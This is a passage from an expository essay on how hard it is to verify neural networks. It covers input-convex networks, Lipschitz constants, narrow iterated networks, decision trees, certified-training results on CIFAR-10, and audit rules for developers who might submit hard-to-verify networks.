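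The highest output can still be hard to find, even when all output weights are positive. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives as an example the graph network from the second section with every edge weight equal to 1. Its output is convex, so each input in turn can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the output, and the maximum over the unit cube therefore occurs at a corner. At a corner, the output is the number of edges between the vertices with input 0 and those with input 1. For a triangle, the maximum is 2. In general, finding the maximum is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

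The developer can sometimes avoid the need to maximize an input-convex network, which is hard. If the rule is that a score must never exceed a limit, the developer can build the score as a constant minus an input-convex network, and the auditor then only has to find the network's minimum. This fails if the score must also stay above a lower limit, because checking that limit requires the network's maximum.

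The difficulty of the audit also depends on the shape of the region. Over any region with flat sides, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner. When the rule limits the change to each of 100 inputs separately, the region is a box with about 10³⁰ corners. Limiting the total change across all inputs instead gives a region with only 200 corners, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each input, so 200 evaluations find the maximum.

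Lipschitz constants divide along similar lines. If we measure a change to the input by adding up the changes to its entries (the L₁ distance), the constant is the steepest slope along any single input. In an input-convex network the slope along xᵢ can only rise as xᵢ increases, so the extremes occur far out in each direction, where the units with a positive weight on xᵢ, or those with a negative one, are on. In

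f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

the weights on x₁ are 2, 1 and −1, so the slope along x₁ runs from −1 to 3. The weights on x₂ are 1, −3 and 1, so the slope along x₂ runs from −3 to 2. The L₁ constant is therefore 3.

If we measure a change by its largest entry (the L∞ distance), the auditor has to try every combination of increases and decreases in the inputs. In the example, raising x₁ while lowering x₂ gives the steepest slope, 5. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations.

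Computing the constant is even harder for ordinary Euclidean distance. Das and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so there is probably no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm. Three other proofs appeared independently, one of them from an AI pipeline. The constant can still be estimated well when there are few inputs. Das and colleagues cite an algorithm by Cao and co-authors whose running time grows like ε^(−(d−1)/2) for d inputs and a relative error of ε. With five inputs and an error of 1 per cent, this factor is 10,000.

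| Question about a one-hidden-layer network with d inputs | Any output weights | No negative output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output over a box | NP-hard | One linear program |
| Highest output over a box | NP-hard | NP-hard; 2ᵈ evaluations |
| Highest output when the total change is limited | NP-hard | 2d evaluations |
| L₁ Lipschitz constant | NP-hard | 2d sums |
| L∞ Lipschitz constant | NP-hard | NP-hard; 2ᵈ sums |
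| Euclidean Lipschitz constant | NP-hard | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d |

An auditor can check that a one-hidden-layer network is convex without relying on the developer. Froese and colleagues group the units that switch at the same surface and check that no group bends the output downwards overall. The maximum network from the first section, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), passes despite its negative output weight because its last two units both switch at x₂ = 0 and their bends cancel. With two hidden layers, deciding whether a network computes a convex function is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, but the auditor can still require non-negative weights, which are easy to check.

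Convexity rules out many functions that a developer might want. Every convex function differs from −|x| by at least ½ somewhere between −1 and 1, because its value at 0 cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends. If a classifier refuses every applicant whose score is at most zero, and the score is a convex function, then the refused applicants form a convex set. The classifier therefore can't refuse two separate groups and accept everyone in between.

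*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) explains that input-convex networks can compute every convex piecewise linear function, but that they need exactly n hidden layers to compute the maximum of 0 and n inputs. Subtracting one input-convex network from another would remove the restriction to convex functions, but the resulting class would include every one-hidden-layer network, so the NP-hardness results would apply again.

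### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

Reducing a network to a single input does not make it easy to verify if the number of layers is unlimited. Froese and colleagues (2026) pack many choices into one number and let the layers unpack them. Suppose the input is 407 and the network has to recover the digits 4, 0 and 7. The difference

ReLU(2(x − 399.5)) − ReLU(2(x − 400))

is 0 up to 399.5 and 1 from 400 onwards. Nine such steps, at 100, 200 and so on up to 900, add up to the first digit. The next layer subtracts 400 and repeats the procedure on the remaining 7 with steps at 10, 20 and so on. The digits then name the variables of a logical formula that are true, and the last few layers evaluate the formula. An auditor who wants to know whether the output is ever positive has to decide whether some choice of variables satisfies it.

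Limiting the width of each layer fails for a similar reason. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with at most four units per layer. They also study a network of this width that maps four numbers to four numbers and takes its own output as the next input, as in a control loop. Here the auditor asks whether any starting point in a box ever leads to a forbidden region.

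Their network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It stores the machine's memory in two of its four numbers, using the base-4 digit 1 for each 0 bit and the digit 3 for each 1 bit. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375. A number whose first digit is 1 is at most 0.5, and one whose first digit is 3 is at least 0.833, so a ramp between the two values can read the first bit exactly. Most points in the box are not valid encodings, so the network uses its fourth number as a flag that rises above zero and stays there as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit.

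The difficulty depends on how many repetitions the auditor has to cover:

- If the limit on repetitions is written in unary, as one stroke per repetition, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is written in binary, a short description can stand for an exponential number of repetitions, and the problem is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, whether or not P = NP.
- Without a limit, no algorithm of any speed can decide every case.

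Bournez and colleagues conclude that certification takes more computation as the depth or number of steps grows, even in narrow networks. Someone auditing a controller should therefore decide how many steps the guarantee must cover. If the units across all layers and steps total at most 20, about a million linear programs are enough for certification.

Small random changes to the weights do not make the worst-case networks easy to verify either, so their hardness does not depend on precisely aligned weights. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of a one-hidden-layer network. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over this noise, whatever the original network, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP quickly.

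The proof needs a wide gap between the two possible answers, so it uses 3-SAT formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. With 6,000 clauses, the maximum output of the corresponding network is at least 100 above the threshold in the first case and at least 100 below it in the second. On average, the noise moves the output by at most about 54, so it almost never changes the answer. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

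### Decision trees: easy to audit, hard to learn

To check whether a decision tree ever gives a forbidden output, an auditor goes through its leaves one by one. The path to each leaf requires certain inputs to have certain values, so the auditor can see at once whether an allowed input could follow it. A tree with 1,000 leaves takes 1,000 checks. To test whether changing one sensitive input can change the decision, the auditor compares pairs of leaves, and a tree of this size has about half a million pairs.

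Trees with yes-or-no inputs can also be written as one-hidden-layer networks. Suppose a leaf requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 for the other combinations of bits. Giving each leaf such a unit, with the leaf's value as its output weight, produces a network that agrees with the tree on every string of bits. One-hidden-layer networks are hard to audit in general, but all those built this way are easy to audit on bits, because exactly one unit is on for each input and contributions from different units never have to be combined.

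Learning a tree from examples appears to be much harder. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) assumes that no randomised algorithm running in time 2^(o(n)) can distinguish Learning with Errors samples from uniformly random ones with an advantage above 1/10 for every large n. The samples have dimension n, modulus n² and errors of size about √n, and the algorithm receives on the order of n log n of them. Let κ(N) be any efficiently computable function that grows faster than log log N × log log log N. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn all decision trees on N yes-or-no inputs with at most 2^κ(N) leaves, even if it may return a predictor that is not a decision tree.

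A second version makes the weaker assumption that, for one fixed β between ½ and 1, no algorithm distinguishes the samples in time 2^(O(n^β)). The conclusion then holds when κ(N) is at least a constant times (log N)^(1/β − 1) × (log log N)². Either version rules out polynomial-time learning of trees with N inputs and at most N leaves.

Both results come from functions that depend on only κ of their N inputs, like Servedio's example in the first section. A tree can compute such a function by testing those κ inputs in turn, which takes at most 2^κ leaves. Servedio had listed learning these functions efficiently as an open problem. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had earlier given evidence that this is hard, but they used less familiar assumptions.

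The best known learner for trees with N leaves takes N^(O(log N)) steps, and Vardi's stronger assumption implies that no algorithm can do much better. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 leaves, N^(log N) is about 10³⁰, ignoring the constant in the exponent, while an auditor who has the tree needs only 1,000 checks. The theorem covers only how the number of steps grows, so it doesn't give a figure for trees of this size.

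Hu's slightly subexponential LWE algorithm does not cover these parameters, so it refutes neither assumption. Extending it to cover them would refute the first assumption but not the second, because 2^(n/ln ln n) eventually exceeds 2^(n^β) for every β below 1.

As with the triangle-wave network, the hardness of learning limits only those who have nothing but examples, which here can include the developer. A developer who trains on data may fail to find the best tree for a task, even though the auditor could check that tree quickly. Christiano and colleagues showed that decision trees also allow a fast defence against planted triggers.

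Auditing becomes hard if the developer adds up many trees, which is a common way to improve accuracy. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula can be written as a tree with four leaves that checks the clause's variables one at a time, and outputs 1 if one of them satisfies the clause and 0 if none does. The maximum of the sum of m such trees is m exactly when some assignment satisfies all m clauses, so finding the maximum of a sum of trees is NP-hard.

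### Training a network so that a verifier can handle it

Developers can also leave the class unrestricted and train a particular network to be easy to verify. Researchers call this certified training and mostly test it on image classifiers. They want the classifier to label an image correctly, and to keep giving the right label when each colour value changes by up to a small fixed amount.

Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on each training image. Ideally, certified training would reduce the highest loss anywhere in the box, but computing that is as hard as verification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain how recent methods approximate it from both sides:

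1. Search the box for an image with a high loss. This gives a lower bound on the highest loss.
2. Compute interval bounds on the outputs over the whole box. This gives an upper bound.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two.
4. After training, run a full verifier on each test image.

Reducing only the lower bound produces networks that resist known attacks but are hard to verify, while reducing only the upper bound makes them easy to verify but less accurate. Bounds tighter than interval bounds are better for verification but give worse results in training. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and co-authors' explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise.

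CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, is a standard benchmark for these methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. One network in each pair was trained only to resist attacks, while the other underwent certified training and also learned to imitate the first network's internal features. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proved that no allowed change alters the label.

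| Allowed change per colour value | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Against attacks only | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Against attacks only | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

Requiring verifiability lowers ordinary accuracy by about seven percentage points for the smaller change and 23 points for the larger one. For the larger change, the verifier still succeeds on little more than a third of the images. Both drops are larger when measured against classifiers trained for accuracy alone, which have exceeded 99 per cent on CIFAR-10 for several years.

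Careful tuning has brought only small improvements. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched systematically for the best settings of four methods. In a comparison with earlier results, their highest certified accuracy was 64.5 per cent for the smaller change, with an ordinary accuracy of 79.9 per cent, and 35.4 per cent for the larger change, with an ordinary accuracy of 51.0 per cent. The oldest method, which uses interval bounds alone, was still competitive for the larger change, and they conclude that progress has stalled. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this size of change, since architectures that limit the Lipschitz constant by design do better.

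Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they report results on. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse. Verification also remained slow. Checking one method's selected networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, though a limit of 100 seconds took only 208 hours and led to the same ranking.

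How much accuracy the restriction sacrifices depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks in the same study reached a certified accuracy of 94.0 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 98.5 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 30 per cent of its range. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of photographs, the best certified accuracy was 30.7 per cent and the ordinary accuracy was 39.8 per cent, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. A developer could reasonably accept the restriction for the digits but not for the photographs.

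### If the developer chooses the worst network

The best remaining argument for pessimism is that auditors don't choose the networks they audit. A developer with something to hide can build a network that makes every known verifier run out of time, or rewrite an ordinary network to have the same effect. The most capable models are also far outside all of these restrictions, since they have many layers and a huge number of units and inputs, and often run repeatedly on their own output. For many properties people care about in these models, such as honesty, nobody has written down a condition that a verifier could check.

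The first part of this argument assumes that an unfinished audit counts in the developer's favour. An auditor can instead reject every network that the verifier fails to prove safe within a time limit. A developer who chooses a network that is too hard to verify will then have it rejected. Under this rule, NP-hardness implies that any sound polynomial-time verifier must reject some safe networks unless P = NP, but not that it must accept an unsafe one.

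The auditor can also ask the developer to supply the proof. The developer knows how the network was built and can spend months looking for a version with a short proof. If every network must come with a proof of at most a million steps, the auditor can check any admissible network quickly, whatever its depth. NP-hardness doesn't determine whether this class contains a network accurate enough for a given task, so developers have to find out by trying, as they have for CIFAR-10.

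For large models, the pessimist may still be right in practice. Nobody has shown that a competitive language model can be built under any of these restrictions, and a developer who accepts a large loss of accuracy may lose customers to one who doesn't. Yao's proposal to limit capability to what can be verified would mean accepting that loss everywhere.

As a compromise, some applications can use a large model to propose an output and a small, verified network to set the final one. For example, if a large model proposes a vehicle's speed and a 20-unit network sets the actual speed, the auditor can prove that the speed stays below a limit without examining the large model. This works for limits defined in terms of the small network's inputs and outputs, but not for a model that gives advice, where the harm depends on what the words mean.
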